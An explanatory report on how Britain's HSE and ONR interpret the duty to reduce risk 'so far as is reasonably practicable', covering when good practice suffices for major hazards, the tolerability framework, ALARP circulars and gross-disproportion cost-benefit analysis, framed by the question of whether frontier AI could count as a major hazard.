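# When good practice is not enough: what HSE expects of major-hazard operators, and whether frontier AI qualifies

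## The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the main regulator of risks from work in Great Britain. These risks range from wet staircases to explosions at chemical plants, and all of them fall under one general law, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and the regulations made under it. The Act obliges those who run an undertaking to reduce the risks they create "so far as is reasonably practicable". For most workplaces this means following established good practice, but for major hazards (activities that could harm many people in a single event) it can mean doing more. Any argument that British law also expects more than good practice from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has to start from what "so far as is reasonably practicable" requires.

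### The general duties

Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking so that people outside its employment who may be affected "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety", again so far as is reasonably practicable. These people include neighbours, customers and passers-by. The section does not mention any particular industry or technology. Self-employed people owe a similar duty, but since October 2015 only if their undertaking is of a kind described in regulations.

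HSE calls the scope of section 3 very broad, so it has written a separate policy to guide enforcing authorities in using their discretion. The duty may therefore cover an activity even if nobody will enforce it there.

The law places these duties on the duty holder, whom HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk. HSE does not expect a duty holder to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, or risks outside its control. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's account of how it makes decisions about risk, gives the example of a railway operator, which need not consider whether higher fares would push some passengers into their cars, where they would be less safe. HSE applies the foreseeability limit less strictly when the possible harm is very large. A severe earthquake is too unlikely for most British employers to plan for, but HSE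 thinks it proper to consider one at a major-hazard plant, because it could set off an even greater catastrophe.

The Act sets out what duty holders must achieve and mostly leaves them to work out how. HSE defends this goal-setting approach because it gives firms discretion, leaves room for better protective measures, and allows new technologies and working practices without changes to the law. A statutory list of measures would lack these advantages and would not cover hazards its drafters had not foreseen. But in *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, HSE admits that deciding whether a firm has done enough can be hard, because both the firm and the inspector have to exercise judgement. Regulations do sometimes set specific requirements for activities or substances that carry higher risks.

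### Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading statement of what "reasonably practicable" means comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from the side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and a hidden defect had given way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do this could escape civil liability only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that the wall had seemed strong and firm, and that if the Board had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

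The Court of Appeal did not accept that all roads had to be treated alike. The question was which roads needed support, and the Board had never considered it. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from an advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

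Lord Justice Asquith set out the test that HSE still uses. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets its burden only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be insignificant by comparison. The owner must make this assessment before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

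HSE presumes that the duty holder will take a risk-reducing measure unless the duty holder can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm would stop spending once costs exceeded benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real decisions lie between these extremes, and HSE says that no simple formula settles them.

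Whether the firm can afford the measure doesn't matter either. In its principles and guidelines for its own staff, HSE rules out any allowance for a duty holder's size or finances, because the same standard should apply to all duty holders. A firm may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, and the output it loses as a direct result, but it may not argue that the project would no longer be viable.

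Some regulations require whatever is "practicable", and others are absolute. HSE treats both as stricter than the general duties, which require what is "reasonably practicable". A duty to do what is practicable requires any measure that current knowledge and means allow, whatever its cost. Whether a measure is reasonably practicable also depends on its cost. The House of Lords confirmed in 1954 that a precaution can be practicable without being reasonably practicable.

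SFAIRP stands for "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase in the Act. Risk specialists prefer the term ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE applies the same tests to both, and the difference matters only in formal legal documents, which must use the wording of the relevant legislation.

### Good practice

In day-to-day cases hardly anyone works through Asquith's computation. Inspectors compare what the firm does with what HSE would normally expect to see, which HSE calls relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for inspectors, defines good practice as the standards of risk control that HSE judges to satisfy the law, provided that the duty holder applies them appropriately to a case they fit. An industry therefore cannot create good practice in this sense simply by agreeing on a standard, because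 HSE must also accept it.

Some sources of good practice carry more weight than others. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most because the Act gives them a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that followed the code has done enough on the matters the code covers. HSE's own guidance comes next. It has no such effect in court, but HSE recognises it as good practice from the outset. The next group consists of sources that HSE may choose to recognise: guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution. Unwritten practice comes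 last, and can qualify if it is well defined and established across a sector.

To be recognised, a standard must take account of the risk to individuals and to society, and of what the measures cost and achieve. It should favour eliminating a hazard, or engineering it out, over procedures and protective equipment. It must also state clearly which circumstances it covers, because an inspector cannot hold a firm to a standard with no defined scope.

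HSE warns its staff that a practice may not be good practice, or reduce risk far enough, even if the whole industry follows it. "Best practice" usually means a standard above the legal minimum, which some firms adopt because they want to lead their field or have agreed to it with their staff. HSE tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard merely because a few employers have adopted it, at least until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A firm that has adopted a higher standard may also return to the recognised one.

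According to HSE, a firm that follows good practice need not explicitly weigh the risk to individuals, the costs, the technical feasibility and the acceptability of the remaining risk, because those who established the standard already considered them. HSE adds that the legal duty still applies. If the standard covers only some of the risks, the firm must still address the rest, and for major hazards HSE may ask for more than good practice.

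The shortcut also stops firms from arguing that they can do less than good practice. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the firm must keep the guard on, however briefly anyone uses the machine. A firm may use another method if it satisfies HSE that the method controls the risk at least as well. New plant must meet current good practice, while existing plant must meet it as far as the law requires, which may be less than a full refit. Good practice changes as technology improves, controls become cheaper, or people learn more about the hazard.

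### Tolerable and intolerable risk

Good practice and gross disproportion determine how much a duty holder must do about a risk, but not whether anyone should run the risk at all. For that question, HSE uses its tolerability of risk framework, which it published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended to work risks in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE says that the framework and its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. HSE uses the framework for its own decisions and does not offer it as guidance to duty holders.

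HSE draws the framework as a triangle with three regions. Risks at the top are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Risks in the middle are tolerable, which means that people put up with them in return for some benefit, provided duty holders assess them properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically. A risk can be tolerable without everybody agreeing to it. Risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable, comparable to those that people regard as trivial in their daily lives.

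HSE puts numbers on the boundaries only for risks of death.

| Risk | Level | Boundary it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker or member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Between broadly acceptable and tolerable |
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Between tolerable and unacceptable |
| Death of a member of the public on whom others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 a year | Between tolerable and unacceptable |
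| A single accident at a major industrial activity that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable if more frequent |

The last row concerns societal risk, the likelihood of events that kill many people at once. The limit is strict. A plant exactly at that limit, with an accident that would kill 50, causes on average one death in a hundred years, which is low compared with many ordinary trades. HSE treats such a plant separately because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The limit derives from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed their risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a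 crush in a sports stadium.

HSE calls these numbers guidelines for use with common sense, and none of them is a target. HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better. Agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had a death rate of 1 in 12,984 in 1999/2000, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. A hazard bad enough to approach the limits also tends to cause wider public concern, which often decides whether the risk is acceptable before the limits do. Outright bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes readily into the air and is very difficult to control.

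The duty still applies when a plant's risk is below a limit. If the risk is in the tolerable region, the operator must take every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty applies even in the broadly acceptable region, although HSE may decide that a small further reduction is not worth an inspector's time.

### Permission before the work starts

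Most employers can begin work without anyone's approval, but for some activities the law requires the duty holder to first obtain the regulator's consent, a licence, or the regulator's acceptance of a safety document. HSE calls this permissioning. The lightest process requirement in HSE's ordering is to notify the regulator of the hazard. A stricter one is to draw up a safety case demonstrating that the risks are under control, and the strictest is to hold a licence with conditions. HSE generally treats permissioning regimes as a last resort because they take so many resources.

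The main regulations for chemical plants and similar sites are the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). They require operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit the consequences for people and the environment. HSE regards this absolute-sounding duty as equivalent to reducing the risk of a major accident to as low as reasonably practicable. Operators of sites with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report. Offshore, an oil or gas installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. This regime followed the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

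An operator that submits a safety case at the design stage has to justify its choice of design as well as its precautions. If the design does not reduce risk far enough, HSE may reject the case, ask for a different option or stop further work. But if the dangerous design is essential to the business itself, HSE could not reject it to prevent the business from going ahead, and could only ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such situations to be rare.

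Nuclear power stations need a licence, which HSE issued at the time of its 2001 document. In 2011 HSE set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as an agency within itself to take over this work, and in 2014, under the Energy Act 2013, ONR became a separate public corporation. ONR applies the same legal standard as HSE, and both still enforce COMAH jointly with the environmental agencies.

Permissioning does not always follow the size of the risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the Health and Safety Commission, then HSE's parent body, consulted on licensing commercial providers of adventure activities. The Commission noted in its consultation paper that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing was normally for activities that could endanger large numbers of people. The public wanted licensing anyway, and the regulations came into force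 in April 1996.

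## What HSE's written guidance asks for beyond good practice

HSE wrote its main guidance on the "reasonably practicable" test for its own inspectors, in a set of documents called the ALARP suite. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, the web page that listed the documents, the suite is for activities so unusual that good practice does not yet exist, and for activities that carry a risk of disaster, such as running petrochemical or nuclear plants. Inspectors at most other workplaces can rely on good practice alone.

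Good practice still comes first in the unusual and disastrous cases. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE starts by expecting controls to at least match relevant good practice, whatever a risk estimate for the site may show. If no relevant good practice exists, or if HSE considers it inadequate, further risk assessment will generally inform the choice of controls. An alarming estimate can therefore mean that a firm has to do more than follow good practice.

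### When good practice is enough

In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE accepts that following relevant good practice alone may be enough to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (paragraph 3.6). For example, recognised standards give designers, manufacturers, suppliers and importers of equipment a realistic way to meet their duties under the Act. But good practice alone may not be enough, depending on the level of risk and the complexity of the situation (paragraph 3.7). For example, HSE may require additional measures in a high-hazard situation that is "not fully within the scope of the good practice".

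That example requires both that many people are at risk from one event and that existing good practice does not fully cover the case. A chlorine store that could kill hundreds of people would not fit the example if a current standard covered it completely. It might still fit the more general statement before the example, which mentions only risk and complexity. HSE does not say how high the risk or how complex the situation has to be. It also uses "may" in both paragraphs, so paragraph 3.7 is not a rule that good practice is never enough for major hazards.

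At the end of the paragraph, HSE adds that where the potential consequences are high, it gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. For example, fitting a relief valve would count for more than calculating that the vessel will almost never need one. HSE does not make this point depend on the scope of good practice, so it applies even where a standard covers the case.

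In paragraph 3.8, HSE sets out five steps for such situations. A hypothetical example is a depot that stores flammable gas beside a housing estate and follows an industry code written to protect the depot's workers.

1. The operator reviews its accident scenarios and its arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating accidents. This brings the housing estate into the assessment.
2. It identifies the relevant good practice, in this case the industry code.
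3. It complies with the code as far as the code applies.
4. It asks whether any other measures would reduce the risk further, such as holding less gas, moving the tanks or putting detectors along the boundary.
5. It works out which of these are reasonably practicable and implements them.

The operator can object to the cost of a measure only at the last step, after it has complied with the code and listed the other measures that would work.

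HSE also expects more than good practice from new plant, whether or not the hazard is high. In paragraph 3.12, it treats current good practice as a starting point for any new plant, installation or situation, and asks for consideration of other options that might reduce the risk further. "New" does not have to mean new technology, so a second copy of an ordinary warehouse is also a new installation.

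HSE suggests, as a guide, that designers aim for the levels of safety that other "best practice" designs have achieved. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers design, sets a firmer expectation that a new facility should be no riskier than the best existing practice for comparable functions. This seems to conflict with HSE's instruction to inspectors not to enforce a standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. The two are consistent if designers should measure their work against best practice, but HSE must still evaluate that practice before enforcing it. The design guidance supports this reading, since HSE thinks it reasonable, when some firms achieve a higher standard, for inspectors to ask others in similar work whether that standard has in effect become good practice.

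### The two questions for chemical sites

HSE gave more detailed instructions to its Hazardous Installations Directorate, which dealt with major hazards, in two circulars. It has since withdrawn both, so they are evidence of what it used to expect. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39) covered safety cases and safety reports in general. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37) covered the chemical plants and similar sites that fall under COMAH.

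In circular 39, HSE described relevant good practice as the minimum standard for compliance. It warned that for some hazards under safety case regimes, good practice might be absent, irrelevant or too narrow. It also said that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. That is a large gap, because the people COMAH is meant to protect include neighbours. It also suggests that the invented gas depot is a fairly ordinary case.

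Inspectors first had to decide whether good practice made the risks at the particular site as low as reasonably practicable. If it did, the operator only had to follow it and meet COMAH's specific requirements. Otherwise, the operator had to consider every option for reducing the risk and implement all those that were reasonably practicable "or are necessary to reduce risks to a broadly acceptable level". Taken literally, those last words go further than the Act, which never requires a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE may have meant only that an operator could stop adding measures once the risk was broadly acceptable.

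Under Circular 37, whether good practice was enough depended on the level of risk. HSE would regard good practice as satisfying COMAH if the operator could show that the societal risk was broadly acceptable, allowing for uncertainty, and if no person or group bore a relatively high individual risk that the operator could reasonably reduce. An operator whose individual risks were also broadly acceptable could base its case on codes and standards, provided they were up to date and relevant to the site. HSE assumed further measures at such a site would not be reasonably practicable, but still wanted operators to consider any that were obvious and cheap. If the risks were tolerable but not broadly acceptable, the operator had to make a case specific to the site. If they were intolerable, it had to reduce them almost regardless of cost.

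For the site-specific case, the operator had to answer two questions about its major accident scenarios: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the first, the operator went through its operations systematically and listed possible measures. HSE expected that in most cases the operator would find something more it could do, short of shutting the plant down completely. HSE had also commissioned a database of risk-reduction measures so that its assessors could check whether the operator had missed any.

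The operator then had to account for each measure it had not taken, in words or figures depending on the level of risk. It had to implement any measure that looked reasonable on engineering grounds unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A large site may have too many possible accidents to examine each one in this depth. HSE described a stepwise method that some operators had used. The operators first showed that their controls met current good practice, then identified all the possible major accidents and chose a representative set. For each accident in the set, they estimated the likelihood and the numbers of dead and injured, and plotted the results against the three regions of the tolerability framework. They acted on intolerable risks immediately. For the tolerable risks, they took accidents with similar consequences, started with the most likely,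 and looked for measures "beyond relevant good practice standards". They implemented these measures unless they could give a reasoned argument that the cost was grossly disproportionate, then moved on to accidents with smaller consequences.

HSE also set a stopping point. Under circular 39, risks were as low as reasonably practicable if neither the directorate nor the operator could identify any further measure that looked reasonable. This makes sense for a chemical plant, where both sides can draw on decades of experience. It works less well for an activity that nobody yet knows how to control, because a short list of measures may only reflect ignorance. An operator could then satisfy the test and still leave a large risk, and HSE would have to use the tolerability framework to decide whether anyone should run it.

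Circulars 37 and 39 are hard to reconcile on accidents that could kill many people. In circular 39, HSE told inspectors to consider individual risk and societal risk separately, and said that the operator must implement a measure if it was reasonably practicable on either basis. But in circular 37, HSE reported that its current policy was not to enforce the reduction of purely societal risks. It said that operators should look to adopt cheaper measures voluntarily, and that larger improvements might come when old plant reached the end of its life. The policy would matter most at a site with many neighbours who each face only a small chance of death. One accident at such a site could be a catastrophe, but for a time HSE was apparently prepared to let the operator decide whether to reduce part of the risk.

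### Five conditions under which HSE asks for more

These documents describe five conditions under which good practice may fall short: good practice that does not cover the case, many deaths from one event, complexity from combining systems, large uncertainty, and novelty. HSE does not list them together. The grouping by subject is this report's, and the conditions overlap.

**Good practice that does not cover the case** is the condition with the broadest support, appearing in the 2003 guidance, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* and in circular 39. In its principles and guidelines for staff, HSE adds that good practice covering all the risks is particularly likely to be missing for major investments in safety measures and for hazards under safety case regimes. The difficulty is greatest early in a design. According to the design guidance, there may then be little information for comparing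 the risks of different options, and firms' practices may vary so much that it is debatable which is good practice.

HSE tells inspectors in such cases to judge the design against whatever agreed good practice exists, together with general design principles, such as eliminating a hazard rather than controlling it. HSE also says a designer can make its case effectively by starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only if it can show that the current one is not reasonably practicable. A designer who started with the cheapest option and added safeguards might never consider the safest one.

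**Many deaths from one event** is part of the example in paragraph 3.7. In circular 37, HSE also treated good practice as sufficient only where societal risk was low. In circular 39, it told inspectors to give more weight to consequences where a hazard could cause, for example, a major explosion in a built-up area, and allowed them to take nearby schools and hospitals into account. This condition has less legal support than the number of texts suggests. In its principles, HSE says it believes every judgement about gross disproportion should reflect the risk of killing many people at once, but it concedes that the courts have given no guidance on whether duty holders must take wider societal concerns into account.

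HSE's design guidance addresses **complexity from combining systems** most clearly. The designer of a complex or high-hazard facility should use good practice for each component and system, but must also explicitly consider the risks of the whole facility to its workers and the public. HSE explains that integrating separate systems may increase the risk, so further measures may be necessary. For instance, a cooling system and an emergency shutdown system could each meet their own standard and still fail together because they share a power supply. HSE notes that integration can also create opportunities to reduce risk. For complex facilities, it advises duty holders to consider using several assessment techniques.

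**Large uncertainty** triggers HSE's precautionary rule. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE calls its decision-making "inherently precautionary" and says that a lack of certainty is no reason not to take preventive action. Circular 39 turned this into an instruction for operators to implement measures that looked reasonable at first sight if the uncertainty was large or the worst case would create a significant societal risk.

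In circular 39, HSE also set two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle itself. First, there had to be good reason to believe that serious harm and societal risk might occur, even if the likelihood was remote. The reason could be empirical evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis", so HSE did not need to wait for an accident. Second, the scientific information had to be so uncertain that nobody could confidently rule out a particular measure by weighing its costs against its benefits.

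The requirement about uncertainty follows from the gross disproportion test. To calculate the benefit of a measure, an operator has to estimate how often the accident would happen, and HSE warned in the same circular that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the accident could be ten times more frequent than estimated, the benefit could be ten times greater. The operator may then be unable to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, in which case it must take the measure. HSE observes in its principles that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences, so the requirement matters most at major-hazard sites.

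In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Holmes describes in more detail how HSE handled uncertainty. He worked at HSE but was expressing personal views, and he wrote while *Reducing risks, protecting people* was still a consultation draft. Holmes says HSE gave more weight to the consequences when the likelihood of harm was very uncertain. The more uncertain the consequences, the more it considered worst cases, ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst possible. He also warned against unrealistic worst-case scenarios. If a novel hazard resembled a known one already under strict control, HSE would compare the two.

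The main source on **novelty** is *ALARP "at a glance"*, the introduction for new staff. HSE says there that for "high hazards, complex or novel situations" it builds on good practice with more formal techniques, including cost-benefit analysis. This is broader than paragraph 3.7 of the 2003 guidance, because high hazard, complexity or novelty alone seems to be enough to call for these techniques. But HSE is describing how it reaches a decision, and a more formal analysis may well show that the firm has already done enough.

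The introduction also covers new technologies, for which there may be no relevant good practice. The duty holder then follows good practice as far as it can and considers whether it can do anything more. If it can, HSE presumes that it will, but this must be confirmed by comparing the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. Common sense or professional judgement is often enough for this comparison. If a measure is cheap and would reduce the risk significantly, the existing situation probably falls short of the legal standard. If a measure is very expensive and would make only a marginal difference, the duty holder has probably done enough already. HSE reserves more detailed comparison for less clear-cut cases, which it says often arise in high-hazard industries or with new technology that could have serious consequences.

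HSE does not define "novel hazard", and none of these documents makes it a legal category with its own duties. A novel activity is subject to the same test as an old one. Novelty matters because it tends to leave the inspector without a standard for comparison and the operator without reliable estimates. A new kind of machine might need nothing beyond an existing standard that fully covered it, while an old process could need much more if its operator moved it next to a school.

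In circular 39, HSE wrote that it would expect "new technology to be implemented" unless the operator could unequivocally demonstrate gross disproportion. Because the circular is about risk-reduction measures, this most naturally refers to new technology that makes a site safer, such as a better gas detector, and not to technologies that create new hazards.

HSE also limits what inspectors can demand under these conditions. It tells new staff they cannot insist on every conceivable control, however theoretical, and warns them against the temptation to keep adding protective barriers. Each additional barrier must pass the gross disproportion test, like any other measure. HSE also reminds them that a risk as low as reasonably practicable is not zero, so accidents will sometimes happen even when the duty holder has done everything the law requires.

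### The nuclear regulator's guide

ONR applies the same legal standard to nuclear sites, and its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (NS-TAST-GD-005), is plainer about novelty than anything in HSE's suite. It describes relevant good practice as "usually only a starting point" in novel or unusual circumstances, where the duty holder has to show in more detail that it meets the legal requirement. ONR extends this to cases where the underlying risk is high, even if they fall entirely within the scope of existing good practice. HSE's paragraph 3.7 covers high-hazard cases only if they fall partly outside that scope.

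ONR published the current version of the guide, issue 12.3, in October 2025 and has scheduled the next review for January 2029. ONR corrected only minor typographical errors in issue 12.3. In the previous issue, it shortened the guide and made it easier to read without changing the meaning of any concept. Its position on novel cases therefore predates 2025.

ONR asks almost the same two questions as HSE did in circular 37: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? ONR expects the duty holder to compare options especially thoroughly where risks are novel or complex, particularly on higher-hazard sites, and wherever no good practice applies. The duty holder should document every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and choose the safest that is reasonably practicable. If the best option will take a long time, the duty holder can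 sometimes put in a simpler one first to get some of the benefit early.

ONR also allows duty holders some flexibility. It writes that relevant good practice "has no legal basis" and is a concept of regulatory policy, though it notes elsewhere in the guide that Approved Codes of Practice do have a special legal status. A duty holder may choose a different approach if it can show that the approach satisfies the law. ONR says this specifically about novel cases, where existing practice may not suit the circumstances.

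ONR also distinguishes whether a risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable from whether it is acceptable, which readers of HSE's guidance could easily confuse. A duty holder may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with a risk that ONR regards as unacceptable. There may also be more that the duty holder could reasonably do even when the risk is already broadly acceptable. Going beyond good practice therefore does not guarantee that the remaining risk is tolerable.

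HSE cannot simply apply ONR's wording to other industries. ONR wrote the guide mainly for nuclear sites, where the operator needs a licence and must produce an adequate safety case. ONR notes that hazards at these sites are often high and situations complex or novel. Still, the general duty that the guide interprets comes from the same 1974 Act that HSE enforces elsewhere.

### The standing of these texts in 2026

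The guidance is good evidence of what the regulators have told their inspectors to expect, but it doesn't establish what the law requires. HSE says that it based its principles on court decisions but that the courts ultimately decide whether a duty holder has complied. Where the courts have given no guidance, as on societal concerns, HSE has had to form its own view. ONR thinks a regulator's view of good practice is likely to persuade a court, but this is only a prediction. Only inspection and enforcement records can show whether inspectors follow the guidance when they visit a site.

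HSE acknowledges in its design guidance that it may have no formal power to halt the design of some facilities, even if inspectors have serious concerns. This can happen where the facility is not an "article for use at work" and no specific legislation gives HSE a formal role at the design stage. In those cases, HSE tells inspectors to persuade the duty holder by pointing out the enforcement problems the duty holder may face once the facility is in use.

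Much of the guidance is now under review or withdrawn. HSE (2025) says in *Guidelines for HSE inspectors* that it is reviewing its guidelines on the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which it published in 2001 and updated slightly in 2003. It refers readers to the National Archives for the old versions. HSE has also marked both circulars as withdrawn, on pages last updated on 30 January 2026, without giving a reason or naming a successor. It does not appear to have published replacement guidelines by October 2026.

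HSE still relies on the tolerability framework. It said in 2025 that it was turning the framework into web pages and did not intend to change the principles. In the 2001 document that contains the framework, HSE also expects controls to at least match good practice, and further assessment to follow where good practice is inadequate. The five steps and the two questions have weaker backing because they come from the guidance under review and a withdrawn circular, though HSE has not said that it rejects them.

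The nuclear guidance is under review from outside the regulator. In February 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued nine principles for applying the ALARP test and a related environmental standard in the nuclear industry. ONR helped write the principles and welcomed them in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). The UK government's *Nuclear industry*, which introduces the principles, confirms that they leave the legal duties unchanged.

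The UK government went further in March with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to a review of nuclear regulation. Ministers told Parliament they would convene an independent expert panel on the tolerability framework. The panel was to examine how the nuclear sector applies the framework and report by June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. ONR has meanwhile begun to simplify its own guidance. In June, it replaced two guides on safety cases with a single new one, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). That change did not replace the guide on the ALARP test.

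## How the cost of a further measure is weighed against the risk

An operator that has followed good practice and listed the further measures it could take still has to decide which of them it may reject. HSE and operators can settle many cases by common sense. For closer ones, they use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the harm a measure would prevent and compares it with the measure's cost.

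### The value of preventing a fatality

The analysis needs a value of preventing a fatality, which is the monetary value placed on small reductions in risk, not on the life of any particular person. If a measure cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one expected death, and the value of preventing a fatality is what their combined reduction in risk is worth.

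In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of new road schemes. In circular 37, its withdrawn guidance on COMAH sites, HSE used about £1.65 million, at 2008 prices. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000, at 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production.

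HSE publishes the current figure mainly for appraising policy, and operators may arrive at a different one. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) adjusts HSE's 2001 figure for inflation. Its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) gives a result of about £2.5 million, which UKOPA treats as a minimum.

An operator that wants to avoid a measure has a reason to overstate its cost, so HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* restricts what the operator may count. The operator may not price a deluxe version of the measure. If the work would stop production, the operator should consider doing it during a planned shutdown. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform does not count as lost production, because the operator can extract it later. Any savings the measure brings reduce its cost.

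The benefit also needs adjusting if the measure moves some of the risk to other people. HSE's withdrawn guidance on safety cases, circular 39, gives the example of a site that stores a chemical in drums instead of in bulk. This makes the neighbours safer but exposes the workers who change the drums to more risk.

### How much disproportion is gross

Dividing the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it should prevent gives the cost of preventing a fatality. Dividing that by the value of preventing a fatality gives the proportion factor. At the 2008 value, a measure that costs £3.3 million for each death prevented has a proportion factor of 2.

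A factor above 1 means the measure costs more than the harm it prevents. The operator may refuse it only if the disproportion is gross, so the limit must be higher than 1. In circular 39, HSE gave inspectors working limits of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the boundary with unacceptable. Between these levels of risk, inspectors had to use professional judgement. HSE mentioned 2 because, given the uncertainties, a factor of 2 may not differ significantly from 1.

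The basis for these numbers is thin. They resemble figures that HSE put to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. ONR recounts that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher risks to the public. In circular 37, HSE wrote only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested", and that it was still unclear how the factor should change with risk. HSE also allowed inspectors to raise the factor if many children or elderly people were nearby, because they are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. The courts have not settled what the factor should be, and HSE has not produced a formula for it.

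In circular 39, HSE treats 10 as the lowest possible limit at the unacceptable boundary, but in its checklist it calls a limit above 10 "unlikely" even for an explosion that kills 20 people. UKOPA recommends 10 to member companies that have not set their own value. It reports that in the Republic of Ireland, where the energy regulator prescribes the method, the limit must be at least 2 and an operator needs a robust justification for anything below 10.

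### A worked example

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people. The operator estimates its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. A measure that removed the risk completely would prevent 20 × 1/100,000 × 25 = 0.005 expected deaths. At the 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, this is worth £8,250. If the limit on the ratio of cost to benefit is 10, the operator must spend up to £82,500 on the measure.

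A measure that costs £200,000 therefore fails. Its cost of preventing a fatality is £40 million, and its proportion factor is about 24. Using HSE's current value would raise the spending limit to £113,200, still less than the measure costs. These sums seem small for 20 lives because the explosion has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's remaining life.

The spending limit depends as much on the factor of 10 as on the value of a life. In circular 37, HSE extended its criterion for an accident that kills 50 people to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. This puts the boundary of unacceptable risk for 20 deaths at about 1 in 2,000 a year. The circular put the boundary of broadly acceptable risk a hundred times lower, at 1 in 200,000. The frequency of the explosion in the example is close to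 this lower boundary, so the operator could argue for a factor of 2, which would reduce the spending limit to £16,500.

HSE resists this argument in its checklist, which contains nearly the same example, with the same deaths, frequency and lifetime. It multiplies the benefit by 10 because the consequences of such explosions are high, and says the operator would have to justify a smaller factor. It also counts 40 permanent injuries, 100 serious ones and 200 slight ones. At 2003 values, preventing the deaths is worth £6,684 and preventing the injuries about £2,600. The total benefit is £9,283, so the operator might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

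The simpler example leaves out property damage and those injuries, which add almost 40 per cent to the value of the deaths in HSE's version. If the explosion would destroy a plant worth £100 million, the expected loss over 25 years is £25,000. Under the checklist, avoiding that loss is a saving that reduces the measure's cost from £200,000 to £175,000, while avoiding evacuation and decontamination counts as a benefit. An amount counted as a benefit does more to justify the measure than the same amount deducted from its cost, because the proportion factor multiplies only benefits.

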